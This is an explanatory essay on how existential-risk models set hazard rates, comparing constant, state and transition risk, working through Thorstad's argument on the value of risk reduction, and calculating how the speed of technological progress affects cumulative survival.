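# Does existential risk depend on how fast technology advances? Choosing between constant and speed-dependent hazard rates

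## What a hazard rate is and how technology can enter it

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Models of humanity's long-run survival usually use a hazard rate, which is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Such a model needs a rule for how the hazard rate changes over time, and that rule can depend on technology in several ways or not at all. The same burst of faster technological development can raise humanity's odds of survival, lower them, or leave them unchanged, depending on the rule.

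### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

A hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet. Suppose it is 0.2 percent every year. In the 101st year it is still 0.2 percent, because it applies only if humanity has survived the first hundred. Seen from today, the chance that the catastrophe happens in exactly that year is about 0.16 percent, since humanity may not survive that long. Anders Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, calls the first quantity the hazard function and the second the event density. Only the event density has to shrink as survival becomes less likely.

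Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative risk. In the notation that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economics paper, the hazard rate is δ, the cumulative risk is X, and the probability of surviving the period is

S = e^(−X), where e is about 2.718.

At a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year for 100 years, the cumulative risk X is 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, and the chance of survival S is e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent. The chance of catastrophe over the century is therefore about 18 percent, a little less than the 20 percent you get by adding the yearly risks. X can exceed 1 because it is a sum, not a probability. Over a thousand years at the same rate, X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent.

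Humanity has some chance of surviving forever only if X stays finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough. If the rate started at 0.2 percent a year and halved every century, successive centuries would add 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on to X. The total would be 0.4, which gives about a 67 percent chance of surviving forever.

People can easily confuse the current hazard rate with the total risk over a century. In the online discussion of an early draft by Aschenbrenner, posted in 2019 as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader calculated what halting growth would achieve using an estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of man-made existential catastrophe within 100 years at roughly 19 percent. Another participant pointed out that most of Ord's figure comes from technologies he expects later in the century.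 The rate at the time could be far lower, perhaps 1 percent per century, and a halt could remove only part of that.

### Four rules for the yearly rate

Modellers represent technology with a single index, the technology level, written A. This is a drastic simplification, because a given level includes both dangers to humanity, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines and quick detection of new diseases. A higher A can therefore come with a higher or a lower hazard rate. The speed of progress, written Ȧ ("A-dot"), is the amount by which A rises per year.

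A single formula then covers a wide range of assumptions. Leaving out safety policy, the version that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give in their conference slides for *Existential Risk and Growth* is

δ = f(A) × Ȧ^ζ.

Here f(A) is a number that may vary with the technology level, and ζ (zeta), the speed exponent, is the power to which speed is raised in the hazard rate.

Under a constant hazard, f(A) has the same value for every A and ζ is 0, so δ never changes. Lightning is roughly this kind of hazard for a house on an open hillside, since the yearly chance of a strike is the same whether the owner cooks on a wood stove or an induction hob. Sandberg's examples of constant hazards are asteroids and supernovas.

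State risk is risk that accrues for each year spent at a given technology level. Here ζ is still 0, but f(A) varies, so δ = f(A). A tenant who moves between flats, some with bad wiring, faces a similar risk of fire. Her risk depends on which flats she lives in and how many nights she sleeps in each, while moving adds no risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples are knowledge that persists once someone has it, such as how to make nuclear weapons or how to deter their use. Constant hazard is the special case in which f(A) is the same at every technology level.

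Transition risk builds up with each technological step. When ζ = 1, the formula becomes δ = f(A) × Ȧ, the risk per step times the number of steps per year. An everyday analogy is climbing a staircase with some rotten treads. Each tread has its own chance of breaking, however fast the climber goes, and a climber who stops on a tread that has held is safe. Real examples in the slides include working in a frontier virology lab and building an AI with unknown but immediate effects.

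We can define a step as one more unit of A or as a given percentage increase in A, which makes steps larger in absolute terms as technology advances. The economist Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model essentially uses percentage steps. A given percentage increase in technology always carries the same danger, so δ is a constant times Ȧ/A. If technology has long grown at a steady percentage rate, the yearly hazard in this model is steady too. Anyone who uses percentage steps and believes that the hazard has risen must then suppose that later steps are more dangerous than earlier ones.

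When ζ is above 1, the yearly rate rises more than in proportion to speed. Dividing it by the number of steps per year gives the risk of a single step, f(A) × Ȧ^(ζ−1), which grows with speed. The staircase is now icy, so a person who runs down it is more likely to fall at each stair than a person who walks. Similarly, running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running the same experiments one after another. The formula also allows ζ between 0 and 1, in which case faster progress makes each step safer.

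The rules differ most plainly in what happens to the yearly rate when technology stops or speeds up:

| Rule | Formula | Yearly rate if technology stops | Yearly rate at a given level if speed doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | δ = a fixed number | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| State risk | δ = f(A) | Stays at f(A) | Unchanged |
| Transition risk | δ = f(A) × Ȧ | Zero | Doubles |
| More than proportional to speed (here ζ = 2) | δ = f(A) × Ȧ² | Zero | Quadruples |

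### What "independent of speed" can mean

The claim that existential risk is independent of the speed of progress could mean any of three things.

One possibility is constant hazard, in which technology doesn't affect the yearly rate. Neither the level of technology nor the speed of its advance appears in the formula, so the cumulative risk over a century is the same whatever people invent.

It could also mean that the yearly rate depends on how advanced technology is but not on how fast it is advancing. A civilisation at level A then faces the same yearly rate whether it passes through that level quickly or stays there permanently. Its total risk still depends on speed, because speed determines how many years it spends there.

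On the remaining reading, each step is equally risky at any speed. This reading is the most confusing, because the yearly rate still depends on speed. Suppose ten steps lie ahead and each adds 0.01 to cumulative risk. At one step a year, the hazard rate is 1 percent a year for ten years. At two steps a year, it is 2 percent a year for five years. Cumulative risk is 0.1 in both cases, so the chance of surviving all ten steps is about 90 percent. Someone who looked only at the yearly rate would wrongly conclude that acceleration (passing through the same sequence of technology levels in less time) had doubled the total risk.

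The difference between counting years and counting steps came up in the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft. He had plotted the hazard rate against time, and in his graph faster growth made the curve narrower but no taller. A commenter could not see why. If faster growth only brings the same dangerous inventions closer together, the commenter reasoned, the curve should also get taller, and the area under it, the cumulative risk, should stay about the same. The commenter was thinking of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of inventing to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, fatal to civilisation. Drawing faster does not change how many black balls there are. This reasoning holds if risk comes from each technological step, but not if it comes from each year spent at a given level of technology.

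Another participant compared the puzzle to the question of whether to walk or run through the rain, and suggested a variant in which the drops hang still. A slower walker catches more falling rain from above, but if the drops don't move, how wet the walker gets depends only on the distance covered.

### How the question developed

*State vs. step risk* (2024), an entry in an effective altruism wiki, says that Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction between state risks and step risks (his name for transition risks) in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and also notes a 2013 mention by Nick Beckstead. The entry uses an asteroid collision as its example of a state risk. Without any effort at deflection, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. For step risks, the length of the transition does not in general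 determine the total risk, so there is no presumption for or against delay.

Sandberg described the same contrast using survival curves. If one plots the probability of survival on a logarithmic scale, a constant hazard gives a straight line whose slope is the hazard rate, and a transition risk makes the line drop at a single moment. For somebody looking back from a later date, it makes no difference when the drop came, as long as it did not alter the hazard afterwards and its size did not depend on its timing. The second condition is a strong assumption, since Sandberg lists the order in which technologies arrive as one of the things that could change the size of the drop.

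Aschenbrenner's draft, posted in September 2019, modeled how economic growth affects existential risk. In the model, risk first rises and then falls as the world gets richer and spends more on safety. This gave an economic argument for the "time of perils", the hypothesis that the hazard rate is high now and will later fall to a very low level. Most of the draft's graphs and results concerned risk from what an economy produces at a given time, with no separate term for the danger of new experiments.

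Philip Trammell, who had supervised the project, became a co-author, and their December 2024 version includes the speed exponent in a section on transition risk. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, published with the research organisation Forethought in July 2024, Ord argued that the usual case for speeding up progress depends on whether doing so also brings forward humanity's end.

In the abstract of a further revision, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to earlier studies that treat stagnation (staying at one technology level for good) as perfectly safe, and they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. But they also say that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rate is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", meaning ζ is above 1, in a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026),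 a business newsletter.

### What a good rule has to do

A rule for the hazard rate should fit the available evidence. A constant rate of 0.2 percent a year may be reasonable for the coming century, but it fits the past poorly. Had it applied for the last ten thousand years, humanity's chance of surviving to today would have been about two in a billion. Either the rate was much lower for most of history or humanity has been extremely lucky.

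It should also give believable answers in extreme cases, even ones that no government would choose. The commenter who questioned Aschenbrenner's graph proposed two. In the first, growth halts for a thousand years. Under pure state risk, danger keeps accumulating at the old rate, but the commenter expected the rate to drop because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. In the second, technology leaps to its final level overnight. Under pure state risk, the leap itself adds no risk, which is hard to believe because the world would have acquired every dangerous technology at once.

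Pure transition risk handles the leap better, since each step still carries its own risk, but it makes the halt perfectly safe, as though nuclear arsenals stopped being dangerous once research stopped. A reply in the same discussion suggested a mixture. If the present hazard is 1 percent per century and four-fifths of it comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, then a halt would reduce it to 0.8 percent. No single choice of ζ in the formula above can produce that result, because any positive ζ makes the whole hazard vanish when Ȧ is zero. To get it, the modeller has to add a state term to a transition term.

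The last requirement is that the rule should not settle the policy question by itself. If all risk comes from years spent at dangerous levels, then leaving those levels sooner is bound to look good, a result Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "perhaps unsurprising". Setting ζ to exactly 1 instead assumes that the pace of a given technological advance has no direct effect on its risk. Either assumption may be correct, but a modeller without independent evidence for it should try other values of ζ and other mixtures of state and transition risk, and report where the conclusion about faster progress reverses.

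## Starting with a constant rate, and knowing when it is good enough

A modeller who starts with a constant hazard rate has to estimate only one number, and can then calculate humanity's chance of surviving to any date.

### What one number implies

If the hazard rate is δ every year, cumulative risk after t years is δt, so the chance of surviving that long is

S(t) = e^(−δt).

With a constant hazard rate δ, the probability of survival falls by the same proportion in every period of equal length. This is called exponential survival. The expected remaining lifetime is the area under the survival curve, which is 1/δ. The median is shorter, at about 0.69/δ, because a few very long lifetimes raise the average.

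The *Stern Review*, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, allowed for a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction each year. Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* is one in six over a century. If that risk were spread evenly, the constant rate δ would satisfy e^(−100δ) = 5/6, which gives about 0.18 percent a year. Ord does not believe that the risk is even or that it will continue at this level, so the right-hand column below is hypothetical, not his forecast.

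| | 0.1 percent a year | 0.18 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected remaining life | 1,000 years | About 550 years |
| Median remaining life | About 690 years | About 380 years |
| Chance of surviving 100 years | 90 percent | 83 percent |
| Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 37 percent | 16 percent |
| Chance of surviving 10,000 years | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 83 million |

With a constant rate, a civilisation's chance of surviving another s years also doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. If it has survived t years, that chance is e^(−δ(t+s)) / e^(−δt) = e^(−δs). A civilisation that has lasted a million years therefore has the same expected remaining lifetime as one that began yesterday. By contrast, Sandberg notes that people's yearly chance of dying rises exponentially as they age, so most of a generation survives for decades and then dies within a fairly short span.

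Since δt grows without limit, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and a lower rate only postpones it.

A constant hazard rate does not depend on technology, so at 0.1 percent a year humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting another thousand years whether technology stagnates or doubles every decade. Progress can still make the surviving years better, and it can change how far technology gets before a catastrophe. Suppose some invention lies 300 steps ahead. Humanity has a 74 percent chance of surviving long enough to make it at one step a year, and an 86 percent chance at two. If the invention were a defence against asteroids that made everyone safer, the hazard rate would fall once people had built it and would no longer be constant.

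### Thorstad's argument from constant risk

Many people who write about existential risk believe both that the risk this century is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that the first belief usually counts against the second, even though it seems to support it.

He starts from a simple model of Ord's. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, each carries the same probability r of extinction, and nothing of value comes after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

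V = v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r.

The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if r is 20 percent, but 999 times as much if r is 0.1 percent.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1−r)/r for all later ones, or v/r in total. The expected gain is the product of the two, fv, which does not depend on r.

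Halving a 20 percent risk, for instance, adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v, while halving a 2 percent risk adds 1 percentage point to the chance of reaching one worth 50v. Either reduction is worth v/2, the value of half a century. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only v, which is large but not astronomical.

The pessimist's case is weaker still if we measure the reduction in percentage points. Taking one point off a 20 percent risk is worth 0.05v, while taking one point off a 2 percent risk is worth 0.5v, because the future is likely to last longer when the risk is lower.

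Thorstad then relaxes the other assumptions to test whether the result holds. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when r is 20 percent and 50v when r is 0.2 percent. If value grows with the square of that number, these values become 4.5v and almost 50,000v. So growth can make risk reduction enormously valuable, but mainly for people who think the risk is low.

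A permanent reduction in risk helps less than one might expect. If the risk is 20 percent per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth five-ninths of a century. Even cutting it by nine-tenths is worth only 45 centuries.

### The dispute over a time of perils

Thorstad finds that a time of perils would rescue the pessimist's case for reducing risk. In this scenario, risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops for good to a much lower level, so cutting this century's risk also improves humanity's chance of reaching a long, safe future. If r is 20 percent, the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by one-tenth is worth 160v. One sentence in the paper gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1 percent, but the formula and the table beside it give 16v.

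The perilous period also has to be short. If it lasts 20 centuries, the 160v falls to 3v, and if it lasts 50, to 0.1v. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, since a long life probably follows. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

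He doubts there are good reasons to expect a short time of perils. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology has given people unprecedented power to destroy. Future technology will be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning, risk should rise. To avoid that conclusion, a pessimist has to explain how humanity will soon learn to control the danger.

One explanation for the drop in risk, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, so he considers particular virtues. A more united humanity would care about everyone's safety, not just one nation's. But several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, so unity could multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty. He thinks risk has to fall by much more than that could achieve. More patient institutions might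 also help, but he doubts voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

Settling other planets is another proposed way to reduce existential risk. It would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six for total existential risk. An engineered pathogen or a hostile AI that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars as well. The distances between stars might give real protection, but only after many millennia. Thorstad is also unconvinced that growing wealth will lead societies to spend enough on safety.

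In the discussion of Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, a commenter called Larks objected that Thorstad had put artificial intelligence aside in a footnote, although it is the main reason that many people expect a time of perils. They hope that an AI with the right goals would permanently control the other dangers. Another commenter, titotal, called the idea that AI would bring all risks almost to zero forever wishful thinking, and pointed out that an AI that permanently halved a 20 percent risk would raise the value of the future only from 4v to 9v. But titotal came to agree that the subject needed more than a footnote. Thorstad cannot show that a time of perils is unlikely through objections to the appeals to wisdom and space settlement if the leading argument for one remains unexamined.

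Wei Dai asked what could plausibly keep risk at 10 percent per century forever. Once people have discovered nearly all possible technology, no new invention can surprise them, and they can build defences against every known danger. The risk would stay high only if some threat had no practical defence. One candidate is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which space changes state and destroys everything in its path. Dai put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20 percent.

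Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, thinks it quite likely that the hazard rate will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology will make humanity immune to natural disasters. *Time of perils* (2022), a wiki entry, reproduces his forecast.

These replies are forecasts too, and a defence that works in theory may fail in practice. But Dai's question exposes a weakness in treating a constant rate as the cautious default. A risk of 20 percent per century can last for ever only if new dangers keep appearing or an old one has no remedy, and that needs an argument too. A rate that high also does not fit humanity's long past, so anyone who accepts it for today already believes that the rate has changed at least once. It may still never come back down.

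The time of perils can affect the valuation even if it is improbable. In the favourable case above, a one-tenth cut is worth 160v, while under constant risk it is worth 0.1v. If the favourable case has a probability of just 1 percent and constant risk has the other 99 percent, the expected value is about 1.7v, and nearly all of it comes from the favourable case. That case contributes more than constant risk does unless its probability is below about one in 1,600. The main question is whether anyone can justify so low a probability for a short time of perils followed by lasting safety.

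### When a constant rate is good enough

A constant rate is a sound starting point because a model with one parameter is easy to check, and its user cannot hide a hopeful assumption about future safety in the shape of a curve. It also provides a baseline. If a more complex model gives a different answer, the modeller can trace the difference to whatever made the rate change.

A constant rate can describe a world in which disasters vary widely in size. In one of Sandberg's examples, disasters strike at an average rate λ, and each has a probability p of being large enough to kill everyone. If survivors rebuild the population before the next disaster, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−pλt), whatever the distribution of sizes. Slower rebuilding leaves people vulnerable for longer, but over long periods the chance of survival still falls exponentially, at a slightly higher rate.

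Fossils also give some support for a constant rate. Sandberg cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen's finding that, within a family of organisms, species die out at a roughly constant rate however old they are. The fit isn't perfect, since one analysis of foraminifera, a group of single-celled sea creatures, found that the chance of extinction rose from 8 percent per million years for young species to 17 percent for species 40 million years old. This is reasonable evidence for using a constant rate for natural hazards, but it doesn't cover hazards that a species creates through its own technology.

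Some modellers use a constant rate as an average. The chance of surviving to a given date depends only on cumulative risk, so the correct average gives exactly the right chance even if the rate varies from year to year. A constant rate is good enough for someone who wants to know only the chance of reaching the year 2126 and has a good estimate of the average rate until then.

A constant rate can mislead someone who wants to estimate the value of the years in between. Thorstad, replying to a reader, called it a reasonable rough average if risk varies little between centuries, but a bad one if risk varies a lot. Suppose two worlds each have a cumulative hazard of 1 over ten centuries. In the first, every century adds 0.1. In the second, the first two centuries add 0.5 each and the other eight add nothing. The chance of surviving all ten centuries is 37 percent in both worlds, but the expected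 number of centuries survived is 6.0 in the first and only 3.9 in the second, where catastrophe tends to come early. Using the average rate of 0.1 for the second world would overstate the value of those thousand years by about half.

If the second world stayed safe after the tenth century, extending the average beyond that point would cause the opposite error. The constant-rate model would still predict the survivors' eventual destruction, even though they would have an unlimited future. An average is therefore reliable only over the period the modeller used to calculate it.

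### When the rate itself is uncertain

Nobody knows the true rate, and averaging over possible rates causes a different problem. Suppose that the rate is constant but could, with equal probability, be either 0.1 percent or 0.001 percent a year. The mean is 0.0505 percent, which gives a 60 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years. The correct method is to work out survival at each rate first and then average the results:

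½ × e^(−1) + ½ × e^(−0.01) = 68 percent.

Over 10,000 years the gap is much wider. Using the mean rate gives a 0.6 percent chance of survival, but the correct figure is 45 percent. Nearly all of that 45 percent comes from the possibility that the rate is low, because humanity would be very unlikely to survive that long at the higher rate.

The effective hazard rate (the rate that someone uncertain between the two should expect, given survival so far) therefore falls over time, although the true rate never changes. Today it is 0.0505 percent a year. After a thousand years of survival, the probability that humanity faces the higher rate has dropped from 50 to 27 percent, and the effective rate is about 0.028 percent a year. The effective rate falls because survival is evidence that the true rate is the lower one, whereas in a time of perils the danger itself declines. Still, a modeller who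 uses only the mean rate will put humanity's expected remaining life at about 2,000 years, although the average of the two possibilities (1,000 and 100,000 years) is 50,500 years.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, applies this reasoning to the Stern Review. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's 0.1 percent is at least ten times too high. The critique argues that if both estimates are equally credible, the rate to use is much closer to Ng's. This is true over long periods but not short ones. If Ng's figure is 0.01 percent, the single rate that gives the right chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.045 percent a year, only a little below the midpoint of 0.055 percent. For surviving 10,000 years, it is 0.017 percent. A modeller should therefore choose the time horizon before choosing a single rate to represent a range of estimates.

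Assuming a single known rate over very long horizons also implies extraordinary confidence about survival. At one in a million per year, a thousand times lower than Stern's figure, the chance of surviving a billion years is e^(−1,000), or effectively zero. For even a 10 percent chance, the rate would have to be about two in a billion. The same critique quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to consider survival for that long either very likely or very unlikely, because we know so little about how people will prepare for the risks. Someone who agrees with him needs either a range of rates that includes extremely low ones or a rate that falls over time, instead of one ordinary-looking constant rate for the whole period.

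Such calculations are still disputed. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, rejects Thorstad's claim in another paper that correcting a few mathematical mistakes greatly weakens the case for reducing existential risk.

### How fast the rate has to fall

Even if the hazard rate keeps falling, the chance of surviving forever can be zero. Sandberg considers rates that rise or fall as a power of time, which give a Weibull distribution of survival times. To see how fast the rate must fall for the chance to be above zero, suppose that the first century adds 0.1 to cumulative risk and that later centuries add less, according to one of the rules below, where n is the number of the century.

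| Risk added in century n | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 100,000 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (constant) | 37 percent | Effectively zero | Zero |
| 0.1/√n | 61 percent | 0.2 percent | Zero |
| 0.1/n | 75 percent | 47 percent | Zero |
| 0.1/n² | 86 percent | 85 percent | 85 percent |

Under the third rule, the risk in the thousandth century is only a thousandth of the risk in the first, and humanity has nearly even odds of lasting 100,000 years. Catastrophe is still certain in the end, because cumulative risk grows with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which increases very slowly but without limit. If the risk in century n is proportional to 1/n^p, indefinite survival is possible only if p is greater than 1.

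In one of Sandberg's models, the risk of extinction falls exponentially as the population grows exponentially, because it takes an ever larger disaster to kill everyone. Early disasters destroy some of these populations, but the others have a real chance of lasting for ever. The same would hold for a growing number of independent settlements. The model may fail if disasters grow along with the population, or if a single cause can strike every settlement at once.

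Reducing the rate also helps more if it happens sooner. If the rate is 0.1 percent a year and people halve it today, humanity has a 61 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years. If they wait 500 years before halving it, the chance is 47 percent. To bring the chance back up to 61 percent, the later generation would have to eliminate the risk entirely for the remaining 500 years.

A modeller who replaces a constant rate with one of the falling rates in the table still can't determine whether faster progress is safer. Those rates depend only on the date, so a stagnant world and a rapidly advancing one would have the same chance of surviving to any given year.

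## Letting the rate depend on technology and calculating the effect of speed

Judging whether faster progress is safer requires comparing two histories in which the same inventions arrive at different dates. The faster history is at a higher technology level in any year, so a year-by-year comparison mixes up how dangerous each level is with how soon humanity reaches it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner separate these two factors by adding up risk over technology levels instead of years.

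### Adding up risk by level

Under state risk, cumulative risk is the yearly rate δ(A) added up over time:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt.

Here ∫ means adding up many tiny slices, and dt is a tiny slice of time. At speed Ȧ, a tiny rise in technology, dA, takes dA/Ȧ years. Replacing dt with dA/Ȧ gives the same total in another form:

X = ∫ (δ(A)/Ȧ) dA.

Mathematicians call this a change of variables. A driver can calculate a trip's fuel use from litres per hour and hours driven, or from litres per kilometre and distance. Dividing litres per hour by speed gives litres per kilometre. In the same way, dividing the yearly hazard by the speed of progress gives the risk per unit of technology.

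In the second form, each level contributes its yearly rate multiplied by the years humanity spends there. Doubling the speed through a range of levels halves that range's contribution without changing the contribution of any other level. If progress runs at double speed for one year and then returns to normal, humanity covers two years' worth of technology in that year and avoids one year's hazard.

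The same substitution works when the rate also depends on speed. With δ = f(A) × Ȧ^ζ, dividing by Ȧ gives

X = ∫ f(A) × Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA.

The yearly hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ, while the number of years is inversely proportional to speed. Acceleration therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is exactly 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. This threshold assumes that society does not respond to faster progress, since extra spending on safety could move it above 1.

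The threshold is the same whether a step means a fixed amount of technology or a percentage improvement, because the exponent on speed is ζ in both cases. A modeller without a good way to measure technology can therefore still ask whether doing the same things faster makes each of them more dangerous.

The calculation assumes that humanity passes through each level once, but the survivors of a collapse would have to cross some levels again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs, heavily polluting industrialisation and biological hazards of the following century. If such disasters happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

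The result for acceleration also applies only if people keep the lead they gain, without a matching slump later. Suppose a new technology arrives ten years early, but progress then stalls until the original timetable catches up. Humanity spends ten fewer years at the old level of technology and ten more at the new one. If the yearly hazard rate is 0.1 percent at the old level and 0.3 percent at the new one, cumulative risk rises by 0.02. If the new level has the lower rate, cumulative risk falls.

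### A 100-unit crossing at three speeds

Suppose that a dangerous stretch of 100 technology units lies ahead. Humanity is advancing at one unit a year, and at that speed the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year. For simplicity, every unit in the stretch is equally dangerous. If humanity advances at v units a year, the hazard rate is 0.002 × v^ζ and the crossing takes 100/v years, so

X = 0.002 × v^ζ × 100/v = 0.2 × v^(ζ−1).

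At one unit a year, X is 0.2 and the chance of surviving the crossing is 82 percent for any value of the exponent. A modeller therefore could not work out how acceleration affects survival from today's hazard rate alone, even if they knew it exactly.

At two units a year, the crossing takes 50 years. With an exponent of 0, the rate stays at 0.2 percent, so cumulative risk halves to 0.1 and the chance of survival rises to 90 percent. With an exponent of 1, the rate doubles to 0.4 percent and cumulative risk is still 0.2. With an exponent of 2, the rate quadruples to 0.8 percent, cumulative risk doubles to 0.4, and the chance of survival falls to 67 percent. Slowing down has the opposite effects.

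| Speed | Length of crossing | Survival, exponent 0 | Survival, exponent 1 | Survival, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a unit a year | 200 years | 67 percent | 82 percent | 90 percent |
| One unit a year | 100 years | 82 percent | 82 percent | 82 percent |
| Two units a year | 50 years | 90 percent | 82 percent | 67 percent |

The exponent need not be a whole number. Doubling the speed raises the chance of survival from 82 to 84 percent if the exponent is 0.8, and lowers it to 79 percent if the exponent is 1.2. A modeller who believes the exponent is close to 1, but doesn't know whether it is above or below 1, can't say whether a modest acceleration helps, only that it makes little difference. Large changes matter more. At ten times the speed, the chance of survival is 88 percent with an exponent of 0.8 and 73 percent with an exponent of 1.2.

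### Surviving the crossing and surviving to a date

People often ask a different question, such as how likely humanity is to survive the next hundred years, and a different speed can be safer by that measure. Suppose that technology beyond the first 100 units is just as dangerous as the first 100, and that each world keeps its speed for the whole century.

| Speed | Units crossed by year 100 | Survival to year 100, exponent 0 | Survival to year 100, exponent 1 | Survival to year 100, exponent 2 |
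|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a unit a year | 50 | 82 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent |
| One unit a year | 100 | 82 percent | 82 percent | 82 percent |
| Two units a year | 200 | 82 percent | 67 percent | 45 percent |

Over a fixed period, cumulative risk is 0.2 × v^ζ, so acceleration increases risk for any exponent above 0 and makes no difference at 0. It never reduces risk, because a world that finishes one dangerous stretch sooner also enters the next one sooner. If the danger ended at the hundredth unit, the fastest world would be safe for the last 50 years of the century. Its chance of reaching year 100 would then equal its chance of surviving the first hundred units, which is 90, 82 or 67 percent depending on the exponent.

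So a comparison at a fixed date depends partly on the risk the faster world faces in the years it has gained. A fixed date can also make the slower world look safer than it is. With an exponent of 1, the slower world has a 90 percent chance of reaching year 100, against 82 percent at the original speed, but it is then only halfway through the crossing. By the time it finishes in year 200, its chance of having survived has also fallen to 82 percent.

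Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. If the next few levels of technology are more dangerous than the present one and later levels are much safer, someone who cares only about people alive now might reasonably want to delay the dangerous levels until after those people's lifetimes. Someone who cares about whether humanity survives at all has to accept that it will cross the dangerous levels at some point, and under pure state risk would want to cross them quickly. People usually assume the opposite, that concern for the distant future favours caution about progress.

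### Why the total has to be finite

Making the 100-unit crossing safer improves humanity's chance of surviving forever only if humanity has some chance of surviving what comes after it. If all later technology adds 1 to cumulative risk, doubling the speed of the crossing under state risk raises the chance of surviving forever from 30 to 33 percent. If later technology adds an infinite amount, the chance is zero at either speed, because the faster crossing reduces cumulative risk by only 0.1 and the total is still infinite.

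A temporary acceleration can therefore lower cumulative risk only if that risk was already finite. A permanent acceleration can also turn an infinite cumulative risk into a finite one. Suppose that technology starts at level 1 and that the yearly hazard rate is 0.2 percent divided by the technology level, so more advanced technology is safer. If technology rises by 0.02 units every year, the hazard rate falls so slowly that catastrophe is eventually certain. If technology starts at the same speed but keeps accelerating, growing by 2 percent a year, cumulative risk never exceeds 0.1 and humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving for ever.

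In the first world, the speed has to keep increasing for the total to be finite. Doubling the speed would halve the contribution of every technology level, but the total would still be infinite.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that nothing in this simple model explains why later technology should be safer. If progress has raised the hazard rate so far, people who speed up progress to reduce risk are relying on what the economists call "the blind hope that the associated risk trend eventually reverses". The economists' own explanation, that richer societies would spend more on safety, requires a model of policy.

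Under state risk, acceleration cannot lower the chance of surviving forever, but it can shorten humanity's expected life when catastrophe is certain. Suppose that the hazard rate is 0.01 percent a year today but that later technology will raise it permanently to 1 percent. Stopping technological progress now would give humanity an expected 10,000 more years, while advancing quickly to the later technology would leave it with about 100. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that acceleration can have this effect in a version of their model where the hazard rate settles at a permanent positive level.

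### The speed with the least risk

So far, each example has used a single exponent. To mix state risk with transition risk, let a be the state risk per year, and let b × v² be a transition risk that grows with the square of speed. Then

δ = a + b × v².

Dividing by v gives the risk per unit of technology:

a/v + b × v.

Going faster reduces the first term, because humanity spends fewer years at each level, and increases the second, because each step is riskier. The sum is smallest where a small change in speed alters the two terms by equal and opposite amounts. This happens when a/v² = b, so the safest speed is

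v = √(a/b).

At that speed the two terms are equal, and each unit of technology adds 2√(ab) to cumulative risk.

In the 100-unit example, the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year when technology advances one unit a year. The safest speed depends on how much of that hazard comes from each source.

| State risk today | Speed-squared risk today | Safest speed | Survival of the crossing at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
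| 0.18 percent a year | 0.02 percent a year | 3 units a year | 89 percent |
| 0.16 percent a year | 0.04 percent a year | 2 units a year | 85 percent |
| 0.10 percent a year | 0.10 percent a year | 1 unit a year | 82 percent |
| 0.04 percent a year | 0.16 percent a year | 1/2 unit a year | 85 percent |
| 0.02 percent a year | 0.18 percent a year | 1/3 unit a year | 89 percent |

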